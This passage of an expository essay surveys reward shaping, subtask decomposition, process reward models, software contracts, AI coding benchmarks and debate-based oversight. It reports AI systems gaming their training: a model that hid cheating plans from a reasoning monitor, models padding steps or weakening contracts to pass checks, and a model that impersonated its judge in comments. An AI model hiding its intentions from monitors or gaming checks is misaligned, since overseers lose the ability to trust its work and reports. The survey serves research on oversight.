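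Since the bonuses cancel, their only benefit is that the agent learns it has made progress before it reaches the goal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, adding the bonuses has the same effect as starting the agent off with better guesses about how good each action is. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value V, because learning would then be easy. In the three-state example, V produced the worst possible behaviour because it was used directly as a reward.

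Jeon, Heim and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that bonuses of this form sped up learning only marginally on a humanoid robot, although they were easier to tune than ordinary ones.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best strategy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Their guarantee is only that the bonus does not change the agent's best strategy, so if the original reward was wrong, the agent will learn the wrong thing faster.

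### The nearest door

An agent can complete every step as well as possible and still do badly overall, even without a loop to exploit. Thomas Dietterich gave a simple example in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, which presents a method for dividing a task into subtasks and learning each one separately.

A robot starts in the left-hand room and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room. It receives a reward of −1 for every move. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is two moves from the upper door but six from the lower one. The programmer creates one subtask for leaving the first room, which the robot can complete at either door, and another for reaching the goal.

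If the robot is three moves from the lower door and four from the upper one, it completes the first subtask fastest by using the lower door. The whole journey then takes 3 + 6 = 9 moves, whereas using the upper door would take 4 + 2 = 6. The robot takes the shortest route within each room, but makes 50% more moves than it needed to overall.

Dietterich calls the robot's strategy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask is done as well as possible given how its own smaller subtasks are done. A hierarchically optimal strategy is the best overall strategy that the division into subtasks allows. The two subtasks here allow the six-move route, but the robot won't find that route if it learns to leave the room without considering where it has to go next.

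The programmer can fix this by giving the upper door a value of −2 and the lower door a value of −6, to reflect the moves that remain after each. Leaving by the upper door then scores −6 and leaving by the lower door scores −9, so the robot takes the upper one. But the programmer has to know or guess these values, which depend on the rest of the task. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed an algorithm that starts with guesses and improves them by solving the whole problem repeatedly. It reaches the hierarchically optimal strategy, but it isn't always faster than solving the original problem without dividing it.

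A good reason to accept the weaker kind of optimality is that an agent can learn a subtask once and use it in many places if the subtask doesn't depend on what comes next. In another of Dietterich's examples, a taxi learns to drive to a given location and uses this skill both to fetch passengers and to deliver them. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a programmer can choose between the two kinds of optimality by deciding which facts each subtask takes into account. If the robot knows the location of the goal when choosing a door, it can pick the right one, but it must then learn to leave the room separately for different goals.

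A carelessly defined subtask can do much more harm than adding three moves. Dietterich considers a version in which the robot can also move west, and the second subtask ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. Because a door is nearer than the goal from most positions, the robot leaves the left-hand room, immediately leaves the right-hand one, and repeats this forever. He writes that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complicated tasks.

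### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

A language model usually writes out its reasoning when it solves a mathematics problem, so a developer can reward each step as well as the answer. To do this, developers normally use a process reward model, a second model that scores the steps.

Early results were promising. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding only final answers led to about as few wrong answers as supervising the steps, but more of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) used 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train a process reward model, which then picked one of many solutions a model had written to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward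 model trained only on whether final answers were correct. But the scores were used only to choose between finished solutions, so the model that wrote the solutions could not learn to exploit them.

Training on step scores proved harder. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues added these scores to the usual reward for a correct answer and found that this could make the trained model worse. Models could raise their scores by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, much as the boat kept hitting the same targets. One remedy was to subtract the scores of neighbouring steps from each other, so that most of them cancel and repetition no longer raises the reward. Ng and colleagues' bonus cancels in a similar way.

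DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 and reported in 2025 that they had not worked well enough for large-scale training. Steps in general reasoning are difficult to define and difficult to check for correctness. Training against a learned judge also led to reward hacking. The company still considered these models useful for ranking finished answers.

Other work from 2025 was more successful. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues blamed much of the trouble on adding up the step scores, which made training collapse. They instead judged a solution by its worst step, so good steps could no longer offset a fatal mistake. This matched the results of training with verifiable rewards in about 30% of the training steps. Their best model also received verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems, which further reduced reward hacking. In *Process Reinforcement through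 Implicit Rewards*, Cui and colleagues kept updating the step scorer during training, using only checks of final answers. Their model learned about 2.5 times as fast as one rewarded only for final answers.

A related approach rewards each step according to how much it improves the chance of reaching the correct answer. Setlur and colleagues reported large gains in efficiency from this in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). In theory, rewarding each action according to exactly how it compares with the best available one leaves the best strategy unchanged. But Marklund and colleagues recount that when Knox and colleagues learned such a reward from human preferences in simple environments, agents that maximised the imperfect learned version did poorly. Rewarding progress towards the answer is therefore sound, provided that the developer can estimate progress accurately and correct the estimates against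 real answers.

Rewarding the written steps can also make them less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to. When they penalised it heavily for writing such plans, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning its plans.

The case for judging steps is strongest where the steps are part of what people want. An argument with an invalid step is not a proof, even if its conclusion is true. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language by rewarding it when a second model finds no faults in them. Using a great deal of computation on each problem, the trained model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard competition for university students. A valid step is part of a proof, as a putt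 is part of a round in Ackrill's golf example, so it can't distract the model from the goal as a ladder can. The second model may still miss an error.

### When the final reward is missing

In most of these experiments on mathematics, somebody already knew the correct answers. A faulty step scorer could mislead the model for a while, but checking the answers would expose the fault and let researchers correct it. The boat had no such safeguard, because its score came from the targets and did not directly reward progress around the course. If a designer turned the targets into potentials and added nothing else, the bonuses would cancel and every strategy would earn the same total, including staying at the starting line. To make the boat race, the designer would have to add a reward for finishing.

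The provider of an AI therapist could have a clinician examine patients some months after treatment, and reward the system for each patient who had recovered. Short periods of holding off could then add to a patient's potential. The system would get a reward when the patient first held off for a minute, nothing for keeping him at that level, and a further reward when he managed an hour. The final reward would be slow and expensive to collect, but shaping would help the system learn from it more efficiently.

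The goal of a flourishing society has no equivalent of that clinician. A city could still list steps that usually help, such as building homes, reducing evictions and opening clinics, and assign each a potential. But to choose those numbers, it would need to know how much each step contributes to people's lives and, to avoid the mistake of the nearest door, what each step makes possible later. These are the judgements it hoped to avoid by rewarding steps. If it instead made reported life satisfaction the final goal, even well-designed bonuses would not fix that measure's weaknesses.

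Rewards for subgoals can help an agent reach a final goal that somebody has already specified correctly, but they can't supply a missing goal. An optimist can reply that cities have never needed such numbers, because a council whose new clinic stands empty can try something else, but an agent trained on a fixed reward for opening clinics would keep opening them.

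## Building a system from components that each pass their tests

In Dietterich's two-room example, the robot that took the nearest door did exactly what its subtask required, but the programmer had not specified what the rest of the journey needed from that subtask. Software engineers write down such requirements as contracts, which are the best case for building a good whole out of checked parts.

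### Contracts and the sequencing rule

A component's contract has a precondition, which must be true before the component starts, and a postcondition, which the component guarantees when it finishes. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) credits the underlying logic to Hoare (1969) and the approach known as "Design by Contract" to Meyer (1992). In Hoare's notation, {P} A {Q} means that if P is true when A starts, and A finishes, then Q is true afterwards. His sequencing rule is:

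If {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, then {P} A; B {R}

"A; B" means running A and then B. If A takes P to Q and B takes Q to R, then "A; B" takes P to R.

The housing office could build a subsidy calculator from three components.

| Component | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove missing rents | The list has at least one rent above zero | The list is not empty, and every rent in it is above zero |
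| Find the median | The list is not empty, and every rent in it is above zero | The result is the median of the list, and is above zero |
| Calculate the subsidy | The typical rent is above zero | The subsidy is one-fifth of the typical rent |

Each postcondition supplies what the next component needs. Applying the rule twice shows that the whole calculator turns any list with at least one rent above zero into one-fifth of the median of those rents. The office can later swap in a faster median function with the same contract without rechecking the other two components.

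A system can fail even when each of its components passes its tests, because tests cover only a sample of inputs. For example, a component that supplies lists to a median function might pass all its tests and still produce a list unlike any the median function was tested on.

Engineers can also work from the whole down to the parts. *ConVer* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a property that a whole program should have and uses a language model to propose a contract for each function. A separate verification tool replaces every function with its contract to check whether the contracts together imply the property. It also checks whether each function's code meets its own contract. The model strengthens the contracts if they don't imply the property, and relaxes any contract that its function's code fails to meet. The program passes only when both checks succeed, so a bad guess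 by the language model can waste time but can't make a faulty program pass.

Depending on the language model, this worked for 82–96% of 45 simple programs, but for only two or three of six programs that read security certificates.

Pirzada and colleagues point out that the contracts have to capture only what the top-level property requires. This saves a lot of work but limits what the proof shows. Suppose the office asks only for a proof that the subsidy is never negative. Then no contract has to mention the median, and a function that always returned 1 would pass. Correctness carries over from the parts to the whole, but only relative to the top-level specification.

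### Small errors that multiply

Most components have not been proved correct, and each has some chance of being wrong. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) reconstructs one office task in which an AI agent used its tools 42 times. If each use had a 2% chance of an error that ruined the result, only about 43% of attempts (0.98⁴²) would succeed.

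Checking each step makes the whole task much more likely to succeed. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) describes this effect in terms of odds, the chance that a result is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A check multiplies the odds by how likely it is to accept a right result divided by how likely it is to accept a wrong one. A step that is right 98% of the time has odds of 49 to 1. If a check is six times as likely to accept a right result as a wrong one, and the agent redoes whatever the check rejects, the odds for accepted results rise to 294 to 1. With one such check on every step, about 87% of attempts at the 42-step task would succeed, and with two, about 98%.

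The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Reward hacking can also make the ratio worse during training. Aksu tested the idea only in simulation, but it explains why long chains of work can be reliable at all. In practice, it means adding a check wherever one splits a task.

### Parts that do not fit together

Two components can each be correct and still not fit together. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025, first version) tests whether language models can write contracts that fit together. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove each contract. The researchers chained two to five functions from a collection of programming exercises, so that each function's output became the next one's input. They produced a verified Dafny version of each program, so they knew a working set of contracts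 existed. They then deleted the contracts and asked models to write replacements.

In one case, a model wrote a contract for a function that adds up the digits of a number, but the contract did not state that the result is at least zero. The function was correct, but the next function needed a result of at least zero. The verifier checks the next function against what the contract states, so it rejected the whole program, although the program would have run properly. The mismatch only prevented a proof. In ordinary software, two components can pass their separate tests despite a real mismatch between them, and nobody finds out until the system is in use.

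Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) included 400 programs in the final version of their study. On the 300 chains, the best model succeeded with only 2%, given eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1%. They contrast this with success rates above 58% on earlier tests of single functions, but chaining alone does not explain the drop, because the tasks also differ. In DafnyBench, one of those earlier tests, models fill in missing hints for the verifier and the contracts stay in place.

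The models also had to write all the contracts without seeing the verifier's output. To build the 2025 version, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 translate 1,200 programs in small pieces, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on that output. This produced 564 verified programs, from which they drew 300 for the test. Without the verifier's feedback, the same model restored the contracts for only 3% of these in eight attempts. The difference suggests that models depend heavily on feedback where parts meet, although translating a program is a different task from restoring its contracts.

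Newer systems do much better on single functions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model's score on DafnyBench has risen from about 68% to about 89%. In *SkillForge*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) verified 91.6% of 178 Dafny tasks within five rounds, using GPT-5.5 with feedback from the verifier. Neither result covers the chained programs, so the 2% figure may be out of date, but it is unclear by how much.

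Liu and colleagues also forbid the model to change a contract while it writes the code, because models often weaken a postcondition to make the proof trivial. For example, the postcondition of a median function could require only that it return a number. This weakness might show up when the next component needs a stronger guarantee, but the last component's postconditions aren't checked this way unless somebody has written a good specification for the whole system.

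### A braking system that met its specification

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and shifting wind. Its software kept the main braking devices shut until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground, because some of them can cause a crash if they open in flight. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, could open only when there was weight on both main landing gears. The spoilers, panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto its wheels, could open under that condition or when the wheels were spinning fast.

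The crew expected a crosswind, so they came in fast and tilted slightly to one side, as recommended for those conditions. The right-hand wheels touched down first and slid on the water without spinning up, and the left-hand wheels followed about nine seconds later. The spoilers and reversers opened only after that. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions in the changing wind as the main cause and listed the braking logic as a contributing factor.

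The braking logic had worked as its specification required, so a proof of every component, and of how they fitted together, would have revealed no fault. In engineering, such a proof counts as verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system does what people need. The designers intended the brakes to work whenever the aircraft was on the ground, but the specification used weight and wheel speed as a proxy for that. The proxy was right on nearly every landing but failed on this one.

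People who have seen a failure like this can write a better specification, which supports the optimist's claim that people judge results and choose again. But the engineers learned from an accident what the specification was missing, and the accident had an obvious time, place and victim.

The same gap appears when AI agents write programs for robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program meant to put a coffee pot on a stove. The robot can lift the pot successfully and still not place it upright on the burner. A check can also wrongly fail an attempt. In one system the paper surveys, about a quarter of failed attempts involved a success condition that was missing from the instructions or contradicted them.

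### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

The research organisation METR has measured the gap between passing tests and being useful in ordinary software. Its paper *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and automatic tests check whether it solves the problem. METR had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Nearly all had passed the tests.

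The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them, which suggests that reviewers disagree with one another or change their minds. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the approval rates were about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

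The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change. Some changes did not solve the problem, so the tests had missed part of the intent. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. Many worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Such lapses make the program harder for people to understand and change later, and tests of what it does now cannot detect them.

An earlier METR comparison, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 tasks. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 lines, compared with 17 in the 2026 study, so the two results don't show a trend.

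The models in METR's 2026 study had one attempt at each problem and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to a reviewer, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. But the study shows that a test score from that period overstated how much finished work an agent would deliver by itself.

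### Subtasks that undermine the task

An agent can also do harm by succeeding at a subtask. Ritchie and colleagues, who work for the AI data company Surge AI, imagine an agent reviewing a firm's software subscriptions. It closes a budget gap by cancelling a cheap tool that hardly anyone uses, but another tool that the firm is keeping relied on it and stops working properly. In another example, the agent converts every contract to a monthly cost to compare them. The comparison is correct, but it hides that one annual contract will renew automatically next week. The researchers did not measure how common such failures are.

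A software contract can rule out the broken tool, because it can also list everything a component is allowed to change. For a short function, that means listing variables, but nobody can list in advance everything a cancellation might affect in an office. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports the same difficulty with agents that shop online. A list of success criteria can't cover every unwanted extra, such as a warranty the user never asked for, so the paper's system separately searches each finished attempt for side effects.

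Training may make agents better at keeping the larger task in view. Ritchie and colleagues trained a model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. A program checked several conditions on the final state of the files and accounts, and a task counted as a full success only if all of them held. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The researchers found that, while working on a detail, the trained model kept to the requirements of the larger task more often than the untrained model did. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the structure of the tasks caused the improvement. If it did, an agent can learn to coordinate its subtasks from verifiable rewards, at least where somebody can write down the conditions the finished work must meet.

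### When splitting a task up helps

Splitting a task can improve the result considerably. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, tested a system that operates Android phones. One part turns the user's request into an ordered list of subgoals, and others track progress, read the screen, decide what to do and carry it out. On 90 tasks, each attempted twice, the system succeeded 79.4% of the time. When a single agent did the same work, with almost everything else unchanged, success fell to 53.3%, a drop of 26.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6).

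The system took about twice as long per task as a simpler single agent. Most of the researchers work for Minitap, the company that makes it.

Splitting a problem can also make results much worse. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model, GPT-4.1, divided each problem into subtasks for a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini. The weaker model received only its subtask and the earlier results it needed, not the original problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

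| | Question answering | Short programs | Hard programs | School mathematics | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| Strong model alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Split, with no checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Split, with a general checker | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| Split, with checks written by the planner | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

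On school mathematics, the weak model solved 90% of the problems by itself but only 57% when a stronger model split them into subtasks. When the stronger model also wrote a check for each subtask, the weak model solved more than 90%. The stronger model had the whole problem, so it could include in each check what later subtasks would need, much as a contract between components does.

Much of the gain came from replanning after a failure. With only one plan allowed, the score on olympiad mathematics fell from 41.2% to 32.0%, well below that of the strong model alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, the method scored 64.6% on question answering, while Claude alone scored 84.4%. This may be partly because nearly all the checks for question answering were plain-language instructions for another model to apply, whereas most of the checks for programs and mathematics were code. Claude was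 also unusually good at these questions without help.

Splitting a task seems to help when some part of the system tracks the whole task and can change the plan. The Android system makes a new plan when a subgoal fails, and it depends heavily on the model that decides what to do next. Replacing that model with a much weaker one, after the others had already been downgraded, cut success to 10%. The models that wrote Dafny contracts in a single pass had no such chance to revise. In all these experiments, though, a program could check the final result. The experiments show how to reach a specified goal more reliably, but not whether the same methods work for an end that nobody can specify.

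### From more code to more benefit

Working code is useful only if it reaches people and helps them. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The gains seem to shrink at each step, but the first drop could occur even if the new code were as good as the old. Suppose that writing code used to be 36% of the work behind a release, and that the rest was deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If AI made the writing 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a release would take 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77, of the time it took before, so developers would produce 30% more releases. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit the figures,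 but it isn't implausible.

He and colleagues (July 2026) found that pull requests at one firm doubled while the share it merged and the share it later reversed stayed flat, which complicates the obvious guess that review is the slow part. Reviewers therefore let through about twice as many changes, without an obvious rise in serious mistakes. They may have become faster, perhaps with AI tools of their own, or they may have read each change less carefully. The flat reversal rate is reassuring about faults that people notice and trace to a particular change, but it is weak evidence about whether code that works today will be hard to maintain, which was a common complaint among METR's maintainers.

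Downloads may take longer to respond because new software needs time to find users, in which case they should catch up in later years' data. If review is the obstacle, finished but unreleased work should pile up, and releases should rise when firms hire more reviewers or improve their tools. If developers are mostly using AI to write things that few people want, neither more time nor more reviewers will help much. The totals for activity, releases and downloads can't separate these explanations.

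Downloads are also a poor proxy for the benefit of some kinds of work. People have limited time to try new programs, so a good new one may take users from an old one and leave total downloads unchanged. A repair that stops a program from losing people's files helps everyone who already uses it but may not add any downloads.

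## Splitting a judgement of the whole into questions that can be checked

Nobody can tell at a glance whether a program or a housing policy has helped people. People usually break questions this large into smaller ones. In 2018, researchers proposed three ways of doing this to train AI systems on tasks that no person can judge directly.

### Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called their proposal iterated amplification. It works in rounds.

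1. A person receives a hard question and writes subquestions that would help her answer it.
2. Copies of an AI model answer the subquestions, and she combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The model learns to predict her final answer directly, without going through the subquestions.
4. In the next round the copies are a little better, so she can use them on slightly harder questions.

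At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only the answers she can work out alone. After that, the model keeps improving as long as she and several copies of it together answer even slightly better than one copy does. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers noted that these tests do not show whether people can usefully split real questions.

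*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Jan Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which a user trains a chain of agents by giving them feedback. The first agent learns a narrow task, and each agent then helps the user evaluate the next one's work on a broader task. For example, an agent that has learned to check budgets could help a user judge another agent's housing plan. The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, which is far from clear for a plan whose effects take years to appear.

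*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. Either system can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the argument should narrow until the judge can settle it. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater has written a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value. The argument moves to a library that the function uses, then to which version of that library the program runs with. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

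In an idealised debate, where the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can check only short steps can settle problems far too large for her to solve alone. In 2018, though, the only experiment was a basic one with images.

### A housing plan, question by question

Christiano and colleagues illustrated amplification with a choice between two designs for a public transport system. They split the choice into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, and then split those again. We can do the same with the question of whether a plan to build 400 flats on a playing field would leave the city better off.

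| Smaller question | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the plan's costs add up and fit the budget? | Fact | A program, in seconds |
| What did similar flats cost to build? | Fact | The city's records |
| How many people use the field each week? | Fact | A count over a few weeks |
| How far will the costs overrun? | Forecast | The accounts, in about three years |
| Will the flats lower rents nearby? | Forecast | Rents in five years, but only roughly, because other things also move them |
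| Has everyone missed a serious risk? | Search | Finding one settles it, but no check can show that there are none |
| How much should a family's home count against a neighbour's loss of the field? | Value | A decision |
| How much should costs today count against benefits in twenty years? | Part fact, part value | Interest rates, and then a decision |

A program can check the first row on every attempt, and people can check the next two with some effort. Forecasts are harder to check, but the city can at least look at how a forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

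Splitting a question further doesn't get rid of the value questions. In the transport example, Christiano and colleagues divided the question about present and future costs into interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and "our intrinsic time preferences". The first two are questions of fact or forecast, but the third is a value question. They wrote that combining the answers takes value judgements, which they hoped the model would learn along with everything else. The pieces can be checked, but with no outside measure of a good transport system, there is no separate check on how the person puts them together. The way she splits the question and combines the answers therefore defines what the model is learning to do.

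*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which looks at how people could supervise AI systems that do safety research, adds that some of the pieces remain hard judgements on which experts disagree, such as how much a particular experiment matters. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but a person who treats the pieces as independent can become far too confident. Suppose three forecasts support the housing plan, and each has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. The chance that all three are badly wrong is 0.8% if they are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if they all rely on the same population forecast.

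### Novels, film reviews and specialists

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried splitting on a real task. They trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People judged the results quickly because they didn't have to read the whole book. The final summaries were sensible but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books. One possible reason is that a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of the ending, so a model that summarises chapter 2 alone could leave it out.

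The research organisation Ought (2020) studied factored cognition, which means dividing a hard piece of thinking among people who each see very little of it. Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Judging the steps distinguished true claims from false ones better than chance, while a baseline that didn't break the claims into steps did not. The steps helped mainly because people noticed implausible ones in the arguments for false claims. Ought warned that the experiment had methodological limitations.

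Another approach is to divide the work by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one, as a heart specialist might rule out heart disease. In a simple version, a model chooses among ten diagnoses, and an expert rules out one of the nine wrong ones at random. Whenever the model is wrong, the expert has a one-in-nine chance of ruling out the diagnosis it chose. If this happens in 4% of all cases, the model must be wrong in about 36%. The experts can therefore estimate the model's accuracy even though none of them could have made all the diagnoses. But this method works only if every case has a right answer.

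### Whether debate helps the judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three short turns. In the comparison, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, and the person could question it.

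Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The debate result is encouraging but modest. Guessing would have scored 50%, and the debate group had a lot of room to improve because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

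*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. Its AI judges had to decide whether a stronger model's answer to a programming or logic problem was correct. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairs neither was true, and debate made no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the conclusion of *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In the experiments by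 Elasky and colleagues, a single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

These experiments used debate to judge finished answers, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train models with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge, and kept the correct answers aside to measure accuracy. When trained without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Within the first third of training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

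With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Without one it peaked at 72.6%, and with verifiable rewards it reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge and verifiable rewards. The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also had the model set out its solutions in short numbered steps for the judge, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell rapidly, so breaking an argument into steps doesn't help by itself.

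The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. With no length limit, it soon won almost every debate, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also limited how well it could explain a subtle mistake. Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that tactics such as jargon and faulty logic moved people's verdicts on detective stories by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

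In all these tests somebody knew the right answer, so researchers could tell whether debate had helped. Kenton and colleagues say the results may differ for value judgements, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to point to the other side's mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports trials in which people played the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. In these trials, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody, including that debater, could locate.

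He starts with the answer he has to defend and looks for a plausible claim that would support it. He wants a claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He then supports that claim with further claims chosen the same way. If his answer is wrong, he ends up with a large structure of reasonable-sounding claims, some of which are almost certainly false, but he doesn't know which ones.

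Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers. The dishonest debater denies this by picking a number X and claiming that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if she could reliably tell which one for any X he picked, she could find the factors, which nobody has managed to do. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this argument, but for every physics question they studied, they were able to build arguments that were harder than this one to tell from honest ones.

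A judge can't reliably tell whether a long argument is correct by checking a few steps. If one of 100 steps is false and she checks five at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. Otherwise she sees five correct steps, as she would in an honest argument. The honest debater's claim that there is a mistake somewhere doesn't help her, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is true.

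Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the judge to find any flaw by checking, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument, and they had no solution. The case for a housing plan could easily be neither short nor robust enough if it runs from planning permission, through builders' decisions and people moving house, to rents ten years later.

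### Making the other side find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply by changing who has to find the mistake. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of these smaller claims and argue that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

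Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and contains a hidden flaw. Bob can express doubt by giving many steps slightly low probabilities. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't reliably show that any particular estimate is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can win if her argument is "stable", meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

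Two invented arguments show the difference. The calculations assume that the steps or pieces of evidence are independent.

| Argument | Conclusion's probability at the first estimate | After lowering every estimate by two points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, all of which must be true | 67%, with each step at 99% | 30%, with each step at 97% |
| 10 pieces of evidence, of which any 6 are enough | 99.8%, with each piece at 90% | 99.6%, with each piece at 88% |

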